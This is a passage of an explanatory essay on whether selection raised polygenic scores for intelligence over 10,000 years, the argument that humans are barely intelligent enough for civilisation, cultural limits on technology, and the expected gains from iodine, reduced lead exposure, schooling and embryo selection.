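A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, weighted by how strongly each is associated with a trait. Akbari and colleagues used weights from studies of living people of European descent to calculate scores for the ancient people. After correcting for ancestry, they estimated how much the average score had changed over 10,000 years, measured in standard deviations of the score among people today.

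| Trait whose variants make up the score | Change in average score over 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test scores | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |

The standard errors are all about 0.12 or 0.13, so none of these changes is likely to be due to chance. The score for intelligence also rose when the team counted only whether each variant was associated with higher or lower test scores, not by how much. Variants associated with higher test scores also tended to have higher selection coefficients. The team found no such trend for variants linked to brain volume, even though these partly overlap with those linked to schooling.

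Most of the rise in the three scores for intelligence, income and schooling happened more than 2,000 years ago, and they have hardly changed since. The Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to the interview places most of the rise in cognitive performance between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, during the Bronze and Iron Ages.

Another of the team's results seems to contradict this. The places in the genome with the clearest evidence of selection were five to six times as important as random places for immune and blood traits, but no more important than random places for mental and psychiatric traits. How could selection have changed the scores for intelligence and schizophrenia without leaving clear traces on the variants behind them?

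When very many variants affect a trait, each one's frequency only needs to change a little to shift the trait. If 1,000 variants make up the score, each with two equally common versions, one standard deviation is about 22 copies out of 2,000. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations then takes the typical variant only from 50 per cent to about 50.8 per cent. In the units that Akbari and colleagues used, this requires a selection coefficient of about 0.02 per cent. Their estimate for a single common variant has a standard error of 0.17 per cent, about nine times as large as the effect, so no one could detect selection on any of these variants separately. But averaging over 1,000 independent variants makes the standard error about 32 times smaller, which is small enough to detect their shared trend.

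The real data fit this pattern. The team had to discard between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before the trends for intelligence, income and schooling stopped being statistically significant, but only 79 for skin colour.

### Could the trend be a statistical mistake?

A polygenic score can be badly wrong even when it comes from a very large study. Suppose that schools are better in the north of a country than in the south, and that 1,000 variants with no effect on ability differ in frequency by one percentage point between the two regions. A study that mixes the regions will tend to associate whichever version of a variant is more common in the north with higher test scores. If this happens for every variant, northerners will have an average of 20 more copies of the versions linked to higher test scores. Their average polygenic score will then be 0.9 standard deviations higher, although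 there is no genetic difference in ability.

Geneticists made this mistake with height, as The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains. For years they believed that natural selection had rapidly made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams, one including Reich, showed that most or all of the evidence came from uncorrected differences in ancestry.

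Scores for education and intelligence are especially prone to the problem because schooling and wealth vary so much between places and social classes. The Infinitesimal reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary genetic studies with family studies, which remove most of these differences. For cognitive performance, more than 60 per cent of what the ordinary studies measured was unrelated to the family results, compared with about 10 per cent for height. Smith and colleagues (2025) found that scores for schooling partly reflect the difference between northern and southern European ancestry, and that this distortion also appears in ancient DNA.

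To address this problem, Akbari and colleagues made two further checks on schooling, for which they had the most data. They first took the variants' effects from studies in East Asia. Errors caused by ancestry in China or Japan should be unrelated to ancient migrations into Europe, so they shouldn't produce a false trend there. The score still rose clearly. The team then took the effects from a study of families. *Not so Fst* (Bird 2025) describes such comparisons as less vulnerable to the biases that affect scores for education and cognitive performance. With the family effects, the trend appeared again in all three tests, but only weakly. If there had been no selection, each test would have given a result this strong about two or three times in 100. The team ran the family comparison for 34 traits, so one such result would not be very surprising by itself.

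The East Asian check is strong evidence that the trend for schooling is not just an error in the European-ancestry data. It is less direct evidence about intelligence, because schooling also depends on persistence, health and family background. The team tried to separate the cognitive part of schooling from the rest, but both parts showed signs of selection, and they couldn't tell which had changed more.

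Hawks raises two other problems. The method assumes that selection on each variant stayed constant, so it can miss variants for which selection changed direction. The scores may also be inaccurate for ancient people, because most variants in a score are only markers for others that have the effect, and ancient people may not usually have inherited the two together.

### Why the scores are not ancient IQs

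The score predicts only a small part of the differences in IQ, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score can't be converted into 11 IQ points by multiplying it by 15. If the score accounts for 4 per cent of those differences, its correlation with IQ is 0.2. Among people today, someone whose score is 0.74 standard deviations above average would then have an expected IQ only about 2 points above average.

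We can't assume that ancient populations gained even 2 points. Variants missing from the score may have changed in the opposite direction, and diet, disease and childhood conditions would have affected people's abilities too. Akbari and colleagues emphasise that researchers measured the variants' effects in industrialised societies. Bronze Age people didn't take IQ tests and very few went to school, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants influenced. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier".

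They provide no basis for ranking living populations either. The Infinitesimal calculated scores for cognitive performance in five broad groups of people from around the world. The European group scored highest with weights from an ordinary genetic study, but with weights from a study of families the African group scored highest, at nearly a full standard deviation above the world average. Changing one technical setting altered the order again. A score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that had almost no ability to predict the condition still produced large differences between the groups. These rankings are meaningless because the scores combined real effects with errors that differ from group to group.

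The psychologist Eric Turkheimer rejects some writers' argument that, since human groups differ in both their genes and their abilities, genes must cause at least some of the differences in ability. In *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* (2026), he calls it "a scientifically empty argument". The ancient DNA doesn't support it either, because a trend over time within one region doesn't show how that region compares with others.

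There is also some evidence of similar changes elsewhere. Barton, Rohland and colleagues, in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. With much less data, they found only 40 clear cases of selection, but its direction and strength were highly correlated between the two ends of the continent, both for single variants and for complex traits. They attribute the correlation to the parallel shift from foraging to food production.

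### Selection today

In many modern countries, people with more education tend to have fewer children. If the genetic variants that help people stay in school also lead them to have fewer children, those variants should be getting rarer.

In 2017 Kong and colleagues reported that the average polygenic score for schooling in Iceland was falling by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, based on data from about 130,000 people born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores, especially women, had fewer children and had them later, even among people with the same amount of schooling. Because the score captures only some of the relevant variants, Kong and colleagues thought the full genetic decline could be two or three times as fast.

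A decline of a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade is about 16 times as fast as the ancient rise in the same kind of score. If it continued, it would take about 630 years to cancel the 0.63 standard deviations gained over 10,000 years.

Studies in other countries have found the same pattern. In 2016 Beauchamp estimated that selection in the United States was lowering schooling by about a month and a half per generation, far less than better access to education raised it over the same period. In 2022 Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui studied people in the UK Biobank and found that selection favoured variants associated with less education and lower earnings. The effect was strongest among people with low incomes and little schooling. They suggest the cause is economic, since people who can earn more give up more income when they take time to raise children. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found similar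 results in the United States in 2024.

These studies use the kind of score in which ancestry differences were mistaken for genetic effects on height. If a region has good schools and small families, its ordinary genetic differences from other regions can look like genes for both education and low fertility. The Infinitesimal points out that in the 2024 American study, the trait that selection appeared to favour most was ADHD. ADHD was also the trait for which the ordinary scores were least reliable in Tan and colleagues' data.

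Tan and colleagues used their family data to estimate the genetic correlation between each trait and the number of children people had. The correlation was close to zero for schooling but positive for cognitive performance, so the variants that raise test scores also tended to go with larger families. If that is right, selection today slightly favours higher intelligence, even though ordinary studies suggest it acts against schooling. But the estimates are uncertain, and there are fewer family data than ordinary data. We therefore don't know which way selection on intelligence now acts, and the direction may differ between countries and generations.

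### Did the optimum move?

The cognitive score in Akbari and colleagues' results rose too fast to have been rising for long, which counts against the explanation that our ancestors were still climbing slowly towards an optimum they had never reached. At 0.74 standard deviations every 10,000 years, the score would have risen by about 22 standard deviations since *Homo sapiens* appeared, roughly 300,000 years ago. The rise was also about 20 times as fast as the average growth of the brain over the past three million years, measured in standard deviations per year. A slow climb also would not explain why the score levelled off about 2,000 years ago.

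A moving optimum fits the timing better. Farming and then dense settlement changed what people ate, which diseases they caught and how they made a living. When conditions change, selection moves a trait towards its new optimum and then mostly holds it there. Akbari and colleagues cite theoretical work by Hayward and Sella in which the move takes about 100 generations, or roughly 3,000 years, for variants with plausible effect sizes. The main rise in the cognitive score lasted about as long, though the dates are too rough for a precise test. Selection followed a similar pattern in East Eurasia, which also suggests that the new way of life was the cause.

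The optimum may have moved for a trait other than intelligence. According to Akbari and colleagues, the variants that raise scores for intelligence, income and schooling overlap heavily with those that reduce traits linked to type 2 diabetes, such as body fat. Selection for leaner bodies could therefore have raised the cognitive score as a side effect. If the genetic correlation between the cognitive and body fat scores were −0.3 and selection acted only on body fat, the fall of 1.04 standard deviations in the body fat score would have raised the cognitive score by about 0.3 standard deviations. Explaining the whole rise this way would require a correlation of about −0.7, or selection on several other overlapping traits at once.

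A trade-off that farming weakened could also have linked intelligence and body fat. Akbari and colleagues mention the "thrifty genes" hypothesis, which holds that storing fat helped foragers survive hunger but became harmful once people produced their own food. If some variants improved mental ability but reduced fat reserves, they might have been too dangerous for foragers but worthwhile for farmers. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, so farming may not have made hunger less dangerous at first.

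The evidence therefore fits a moving optimum better than a long, unfinished rise in intelligence. It doesn't show which trait selection favoured, or whether foragers were at an equilibrium for intelligence before they took up farming. DNA from more people who lived over 8,000 years ago would help most, because it would show whether the cognitive score was already rising before the change to farming.

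## Are humans barely intelligent enough for civilisation?

Ancient DNA can't yet show whether foragers were at an equilibrium for intelligence before they took up farming, but some writers think the timing of civilisation answers the question. Farming, cities and industry all appeared within about 12,000 years, which is too short a time for slow evolution to change people much. These writers conclude that our ancestors started building civilisation almost as soon as they could, and that we have hardly changed since.

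In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this idea, calling humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He says we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were well suited to it.

### The argument in steps

The full argument runs as follows.

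1. Evolution raised our ancestors' intelligence gradually, over millions of years.
2. Below some minimum level of intelligence, no species can build a civilisation.
3. A species that passes the minimum builds a civilisation before it has time to evolve much further.
4. The first species to build one is therefore only slightly above the minimum.
5. The minimum depends on how hard it is to farm, govern and invent, whereas the level at which evolution would stop depends on what intelligence does for a forager's number of descendants. It would be a coincidence if the two were the same.
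6. Human intelligence was therefore probably still rising when civilisation began.

The Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* estimates that evolution took about 50 million years to turn the brain of a rat-like animal into that of a chimpanzee, but only about 5 million more to produce a human brain, with few structural changes. A process moving this fast was unlikely to stop just as civilisation started.

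Civilisation developed even faster. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his book, Bostrom describes history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. He estimates that a few hundred thousand years ago, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to feed another million people, and that by 5000 BC this took two centuries.

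*How minimal is our intelligence?* attributes a related idea to the writer Gwern. If a less intelligent species could have built a civilisation, it would have done so earlier, and would now face our problems with less ability to solve them. We shouldn't be surprised that running a civilisation is hard for us, because a species that found it easy would probably have started sooner.

The third step is the easiest to test. It requires that a lack of intelligence was the main thing holding our ancestors back. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, suggests that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If something else caused the delay, our ancestors could have reached the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation long before they built one.

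### Why did farming begin in so many places at once?

People in the Middle East were growing wheat and barley by about 10,500 years ago, and people in Mexico were growing squash by about 10,000 years ago. Farmers in China domesticated millet and rice between about 10,000 and 8,000 years ago, and people in New Guinea were cultivating bananas by about 7,000 years ago. These groups had no contact that could have spread the idea. Archaeologists count around ten independent origins of farming, although some came several thousand years later.

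These populations are very unlikely to have all become intelligent enough at the same time. Suppose intelligence had been rising as slowly as brain size did over the past three million years, by about one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation. Two populations whose average IQs differed by one point would then have reached the minimum about 17,000 years apart. To reach it within 4,000 years of each other, their averages would have had to be within a quarter of a point.

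A worldwide change in climate is a much better explanation. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that nobody could have farmed during the last ice age, which ended about 11,600 years ago. The air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the present warm period, so plants grew less. Large areas were also very dry.

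Richerson and colleagues think the worst problem was probably that the climate kept changing. Sediments off California indicate that sea temperatures there swung by about 8°C during the ice age, but have varied by only about 2°C since. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers could switch to whichever plants were doing well, but farmers who depended on one or two crops would often have lost their harvest. The climate also changed too fast for people to work out a balanced diet of plants and reorganise their lives around growing it.

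The Natufians, foragers in the eastern Mediterranean, provide something close to a natural experiment. They settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley during a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, then went back to a more mobile life when the cold returned about 12,900 years ago. People in the region began to domesticate the same plants once the climate became warm and stable again. These changes followed the climate closely, over periods much too short for intelligence to have evolved back and forth.

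Other researchers emphasise different obstacles to farming. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* attributes farming to stronger seasons, which encouraged foragers to settle and store food for the winter. *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (Bowles and Choi, 2013) argues that farming also needed new property rights. Mobile foragers probably shared most of their food, so anyone who planted a field would have done all the work and kept little of the harvest. A cleverer person acting alone would not have found either obstacle much easier to overcome.

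The independent origins of farming also suggest that people were intelligent enough to farm long before they did. The ancestors of New Guineans and of Middle Eastern farmers separated roughly 50,000 years ago. Both groups later invented farming, and the simplest explanation is that they inherited the necessary ability from shared ancestors.

### What about earlier warm periods?

Defenders of the timing argument accept that the end of the ice age triggered farming, but reply that the ice age began only about 115,000 years ago. At the slow rate of evolution assumed above, people would have gained only about 7 IQ points in that time, so we would still be close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation even if the climate delayed it throughout the ice age. They add that nobody took up farming in the warm period before the ice age, which is hard to explain if people then were already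 as intelligent as we are.

Richerson and colleagues gave two possible answers. One is that people in that period were "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing agriculture, which is what the timing argument would predict. The other is that earlier warm periods were shorter or less stable than ours, although they warned that the climate evidence was uncertain.

Later research has weakened both answers. In 2004 a new ice core from Greenland indicated that the climate was stable towards the end of the previous warm period, which lasted about 13,000 years, longer than the present one has so far. Stronger seasons can't explain the difference either, because the contrast between summer and winter sunlight in the north was even greater then. Archaeologists have also found shell beads in Morocco that are about 140,000 years old, so at least some people were making ornaments much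 earlier than researchers once thought.

A smaller population might be enough to explain why nobody farmed. Suppose the chance of someone inventing farming is proportional to the number of foragers in a suitable climate. If foragers invented farming ten times in the past 11,600 years, a population one-tenth as large would have invented it about once in 13,000 years on average, with roughly a one in three chance of never inventing it. Nobody knows how many people were alive 125,000 years ago, but genetic evidence suggests there were few.

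Farming can also take a very long time to appear among people who are intelligent enough to farm. Foragers in most of western North America lived without agriculture until Europeans arrived, despite more than 11,000 years of stable climate in places that Richerson and colleagues describe as ecologically similar to the Middle East. So we can't infer much about intelligence from a similar delay before the ice age.

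Low intelligence is a more plausible explanation for the absence of civilisation in earlier periods. Antarctic ice records a warm period about 400,000 years ago that lasted some 28,000 years. Humans at the time had smaller brains than ours and left no sign of farming, ornaments or complex tools. The minimum intelligence needed for civilisation may therefore lie between theirs and that of people 50,000 years ago, but that range is wide, and knowledge and population also changed over the same period.

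### Could culture be the real threshold?

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian desert. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground and washed to make a flour. The explorers copied part of the process, but apparently skipped the steps that remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts of nardoo, grew steadily weaker, and died. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this to argue that humans survive mainly through cumulative culture.

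If he is right, the obstacle to civilisation may have been a lack of accumulated knowledge rather than a lack of intelligence. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, divide the history of complex societies into two stages. First, humans evolved the capacity for cumulative culture over several hundred thousand years. Most of the remaining development was then cultural, including the institutions that let millions of strangers cooperate.

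A simple calculation shows how much depends on passing knowledge on. Suppose that each generation discovers n useful things and keeps a fraction f of what the previous generation knew. The total stops growing when losses equal discoveries, which gives

K = n/(1 − f)

If each generation invents n things and keeps half of what its parents knew, the total settles at 2n. If it keeps 90 per cent, the total settles at 10n, and at 99 per cent it settles at 100n. A species that keeps 99 per cent can therefore end up knowing 50 times as much as one that keeps half, even if it is no better at inventing things.

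*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes the extreme case in which f is zero and everything a generation of animals learns dies with it. That is slightly too strong, since young chimpanzees learn from older ones how to crack nuts and fish for termites. But chimpanzees seem to add very little to their traditions from one generation to the next.

#### Children and apes

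Human children outperform apes most clearly at learning from others. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that.

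In 2012 Dean and colleagues used a three-stage puzzle box, with a better reward at each stage, to test whether members of a group could build on one another's solutions. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of young children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught one another, copied one another and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

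The comparison isn't entirely fair to the apes. The testers were human, which probably helped the children most on the social problems. The children had also grown up in families, while many of the apes were orphans in sanctuaries. And toddlers are a poor guide to how adults reason. Still, the results suggest that some of what separates us from chimpanzees is a talent for social learning. If civilisation required this talent, we could be near the minimum for social learning but well above it for general reasoning.

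#### How many people does a skill need?

Henrich proposed in 2004 that a population must also be large enough to preserve its skills. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most do worse than their teacher, by an amount that depends on α, the difficulty of the skill. But their results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few people do better, and the more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

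−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore improves only if the population is larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 9, the population needs about 4,550 people who can learn from one another. A smaller population gradually loses the skill, even though its members are just as intelligent.

If people become better at copying, so that α/β falls from 9 to 8, the population needed falls to about 1,700. In this model, greater ability and a larger network of people can substitute for each other, so there is no single minimum level of intelligence. A slightly less able species could have maintained the same technology by living in larger or better connected groups.

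Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. They had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and archaeological sites indicate that they had stopped making bone tools and eating fish several thousand years earlier. Henrich thinks isolation left too few people to keep difficult skills going.

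Researchers still dispute this explanation. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanians' tools suited the food available to them, and that differences in environment explain variation in foragers' tools better than population size does. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because hunting seals and land animals brought more food for the effort. Some mainland tools might have appeared only after the island was cut off, in which case Tasmanians never lost them. In 2016 Vaesen and colleagues criticised the wider claim that population size explains changes in Stone Age technology, partly because we know little about how many people lived then.

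Evidence from other islands supports Henrich better. In 2010 Kline and Boyd compared fishing equipment in ten traditional societies in the Pacific. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more tools and more complicated ones. But the study covered only ten societies, so other differences between the islands could explain part of the pattern. Studies of foragers elsewhere have often found that climate matters more than population.

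Experiments avoid that problem because researchers can choose the size of the group. In 2013 Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to recreate a picture with unfamiliar editing software, then pass on advice to the next person in line. Over ten rounds, people who could learn from five predecessors became much more skilled than people who could learn from only one. The researchers assigned people at random, so differences in intelligence can't explain the result. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but a laboratory task with ten short "generations" can't show that it held back farming.

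Culture and intelligence are hard to separate completely. In a model that Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2018, larger brains and greater knowledge evolved together, each making the other more useful. A species needs some intelligence to copy a complicated skill, however many teachers it has. The evidence on culture is therefore consistent with a minimum intelligence for civilisation, but it makes that minimum depend on population and contact. It also gives another reason why civilisation might have taken a long time to appear among people who had passed the minimum.

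### How much of the argument survives?

The argument can work without a perfectly sharp threshold, but only if intelligence greatly affects how long civilisation takes to appear. Suppose raising average intelligence by one standard deviation cuts the expected wait from a million years to 10,000. Civilisation will then usually begin soon after a species reaches the higher level, much as if there were a threshold. If the same increase only cuts the wait from 100,000 years to 50,000, climate, population and luck matter more, and we can't infer much from when civilisation began.

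The argument also depends on intelligence having risen gradually. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* attributes high intelligence to language, which it treats as an extremely rare evolutionary event. If language raised our ancestors' abilities in one large jump, they could have landed far above the minimum needed for civilisation. Fossils show that the brain grew mostly gradually, but they can't show whether the abilities it supported did too.

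If human intelligence evolved gradually, the claim that we are fairly close to the minimum needed for civilisation is well supported. At the slow rate assumed earlier, a delay of 50,000 years would have added only about 3 IQ points, and a delay of 300,000 years about 18. These figures would be too low if intelligence rose faster than brain size, which is possible because brain volume explains little of the variation in IQ. But even 18 points is small compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee.

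But being near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation doesn't show how much higher intelligence could go. Evidence about that has to come from elsewhere, such as the range of ability among living people and the physical limits on brains.

It also doesn't follow that evolution was still pushing intelligence upwards. The argument assumes a fixed optimum that our ancestors were still approaching when civilisation began. They may instead have been close to their optimum nearly all the time, while it rose slowly as they found better food, cooperated more and had more knowledge to learn. Civilisation would then have begun soon after the optimum passed the minimum needed for it, so it would be no coincidence that we are near both that minimum and an equilibrium.

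The slow growth of the brain favours this second picture. With a heritability of 0.5, growth of one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation requires parents to have been only two ten-thousandths of a standard deviation above their generation's average, which is almost no selection. Guppy breeders, by contrast, produced a 9 per cent difference in relative brain size in two generations. If much larger brains had been a clear advantage to our ancestors all along, their brains should have grown far faster. Even if selection was strong for short periods and absent in between, our ancestors still spent most of their time near an optimum.

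A long plateau in intelligence before farming would be further evidence for an equilibrium. Human brains have been about their present size for roughly 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations, so something probably kept their size stable. It is much harder to tell whether intelligence also stayed level. The brain's shape kept changing until at least 100,000 years ago, and stone tools are a poor measure of ability, since people with the same brains have made both hand axes and microchips.

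## Which limits can now be lifted, and how far would intelligence rise?

If selection held our ancestors' intelligence at an equilibrium, it did so under conditions that most people no longer live under. Food is plentiful in much of the world, surgeons deliver about one baby in five by Caesarean section, and most children survive to adulthood. Only some of the limits on intelligence depended on the conditions that have changed.

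### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Anyone who proposes to enhance the human brain should be able to explain why it hasn't already evolved that way. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) called this the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature* and offered it as a quick way to judge which enhancements are promising and which are likely to backfire. They accepted three kinds of answer, and Bostrom and colleagues kept all three when they revised the argument in 2021.

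A limit may now be liftable if the trade-off behind it has changed, because people have new resources or face new demands. A forager who concentrated on one thing for hours might have missed a predator, but an office worker has to concentrate on a spreadsheet for that long. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might make people much better at formal mathematics, since selection never acted specifically on that ability. The improvement might be worth having even if it made people worse at recognising smells or finding their way by landmarks.

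Another answer is that evolution could not have produced the change, or hasn't had time to. No animal could evolve a silicon chip, and some improvements require several mutations at once. Others are still spreading, such as the genetic variants that let adults digest milk sugar. These became common only in the past 5,000 to 10,000 years, so only about 35 per cent of adults can digest it, though the rest can take the enzyme as a pill.

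The third answer is that people want something selection doesn't favour. A drug that made people more compassionate might have harmed a forager, who could no longer threaten enemies convincingly, but we might want it for that reason. This answer requires some idea of the drawback. Mice engineered to have better memories, for example, also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. If nobody can think of a plausible drawback, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution, because the real one could be serious and slow to appear.

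The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge treats evolution as nearly perfect. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution would only make people too cautious. But people who are wrong about why a trait stopped evolving may also be too confident. For example, someone who believes that the mother's pelvis limits adult brain size will expect Caesareans to remove the limit, although most of the brain's growth takes place after birth.

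### Which limits have weakened?

Food scarcity is the limit that has most clearly changed. In countries where obesity is a bigger problem than hunger, people can easily eat enough to fuel a slightly larger brain. Infection is another limit, because the immune system uses energy that the brain could use. Bostrom and Sandberg note that each degree of fever raises resting energy use by 13 per cent. Vaccines and clean water therefore leave more energy for a child's brain by preventing infections.

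Caesareans have made it safer for women who can get them to give birth to babies with large heads. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to increase brain growth slightly in the womb, and cite evidence that heavier babies later do better on tests. In that research, Matte and colleagues compared same-sex siblings and found that each extra kilogram at birth went with about 5 more IQ points in boys, but found no clear difference in girls. Making babies 300 grams heavier might therefore add about 1.5 points for boys and little or nothing for girls.

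A longer childhood would give the brain more time to grow. Among recent foragers, nearly half of all children died before age 15, so growing up slowly was very dangerous. In rich countries about 99 per cent now survive, so an extra year of childhood would lead to few deaths. But parents would have to provide another year of care, and nobody knows how to prolong the brain's growth without affecting the rest of the body.

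Weakening these three limits would mainly allow larger brains, which seem to add little intelligence. Brain volume and IQ have a correlation of 0.24, so a brain 30 per cent larger than average would add about 11 IQ points. Only about one person in 700 has a brain that large today. Even this estimate assumes that brain size causes the whole correlation and that the relationship remains linear as brains get larger.

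Removing harmful mutations is the easiest change to justify, because selection already works against them and removing more need not have a hidden drawback. But they are hard to find, since everyone carries a different set and most are too rare for researchers to measure their effects.

The limits on wiring have barely changed, because more food can't make room for thicker axons. A computer chip, which evolution could never have made, might get around the problem. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that evolution's inability to make chips isn't enough to explain why we lack a benefit it could have produced another way. Someone who wants to improve memory with a chip, for example, still has to explain why neurons didn't evolve to remember more.

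### Why a good answer is not enough

A good answer to the challenge removes one reason to expect an enhancement to fail, but it isn't evidence that the enhancement will work. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, since there may be several separate reasons why a trait never evolved. Even in ordinary medicine, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never gain approval, although most are meant to treat diseases that natural selection would not have favored.

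Modern demands for concentration could plausibly explain why evolution hasn't already given us the benefits of stimulants, but in trials these drugs have mostly helped people who started with low scores. Bostrom and colleagues are also wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy.

### Iodine, lead and schooling

The best-supported ways to raise intelligence correct a shortage or remove a poison. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a fetus needs for its brain to develop. In the 1960s Pharoah and colleagues gave alternate families in part of Papua New Guinea injections of iodised oil or salt water. Twenty-six children in the salt-water group were born with cretinism, a severe disability caused by a lack of iodine, compared with seven in the iodine group. Most of those seven had mothers who were already pregnant when injected.

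Less extreme iodine shortages also matter. In 2005 Qian and colleagues combined Chinese studies and found that children in severely deficient areas scored about 12 IQ points lower than children with enough iodine. Where mothers had received iodine before and during pregnancy, children scored almost 9 points higher than those born earlier. Feyrer, Politi and Weil estimated that iodised salt, introduced in the United States in 1924, raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population and by about 3.5 points on average across the country. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the gains from which recruits the army assigned to its air forces, a branch that took men with higher test scores.

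More iodine doesn't seem to help people who already have nearly enough. In a 2017 trial of more than 800 mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand, Gowachirapant and colleagues found that iodine tablets made no difference to the children's test scores at age five or six.

Lead follows a different pattern, in which the first small amounts do the most damage. Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children in 2005. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre went with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, while a rise from 20 to 30 went with a loss of only 1.1. In 2022 McFarland and colleagues used figures like these to estimate that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered Americans' IQs by an average of 2.6 points, and by nearly 6 points for those born in the late 1960s. Poor children tend to be exposed to more lead, and researchers can't completely separate its effect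 from that of poverty, but animal experiments also show that lead poisons nerve cells. Prevention is essential because a drug that removes lead from the blood did not improve children's scores in a large trial.

Schooling also raises test scores. In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. Some of the best evidence comes from changes in the law that force some children to stay at school longer than others born shortly before them. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, Brinch and Galloway estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year. It is less certain that these gains are in general cognitive ability. In a Scottish study that tested the same people at 11 and about 70, Ritchie, Bates and Deary found that education improved particular skills more than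 the general factor the tests have in common.

Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Better schooling, nutrition and health probably explain much of the rise, which may not continue where most people already have all three. In Norway, scores have fallen among men born since the mid-1970s. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same fall between older and younger brothers, so the cause must be environmental. Removing deficiencies can still raise intelligence a great deal in poorer countries, but it offers no obvious way to raise it far above today's healthy, well-educated average.

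### How much could choosing embryos add?

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Parents could have a polygenic score calculated for each embryo and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

The most that embryo selection could raise IQ depends on how much siblings differ genetically. If heritability is 50 per cent, genetic differences account for half of the variance in IQ, or 112.5 of 225 points squared. Half of that genetic variance is between families and half is between siblings, so siblings' genetic values have a standard deviation of √56.25, or 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) reached this figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*.

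Nobody can read an embryo's genetic value exactly. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in the population, and half of that lies within families, the average gain is

15 × k × √(R²/2)

where k is the average height of the best embryo in standard deviations. For a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, the gain from ten embryos is 15 × 1.54 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

| Number of embryos | k | Gain if genetic values were known exactly | Gain with a score explaining 10% of variance |
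|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 8.4 |

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, and few couples have even ten. Many embryos also fail to develop after transfer. If each had a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and doctors transferred them one at a time starting with the highest score, a couple with ten embryos would gain a little under 4 points instead of 5.

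#### How accurate are the scores?

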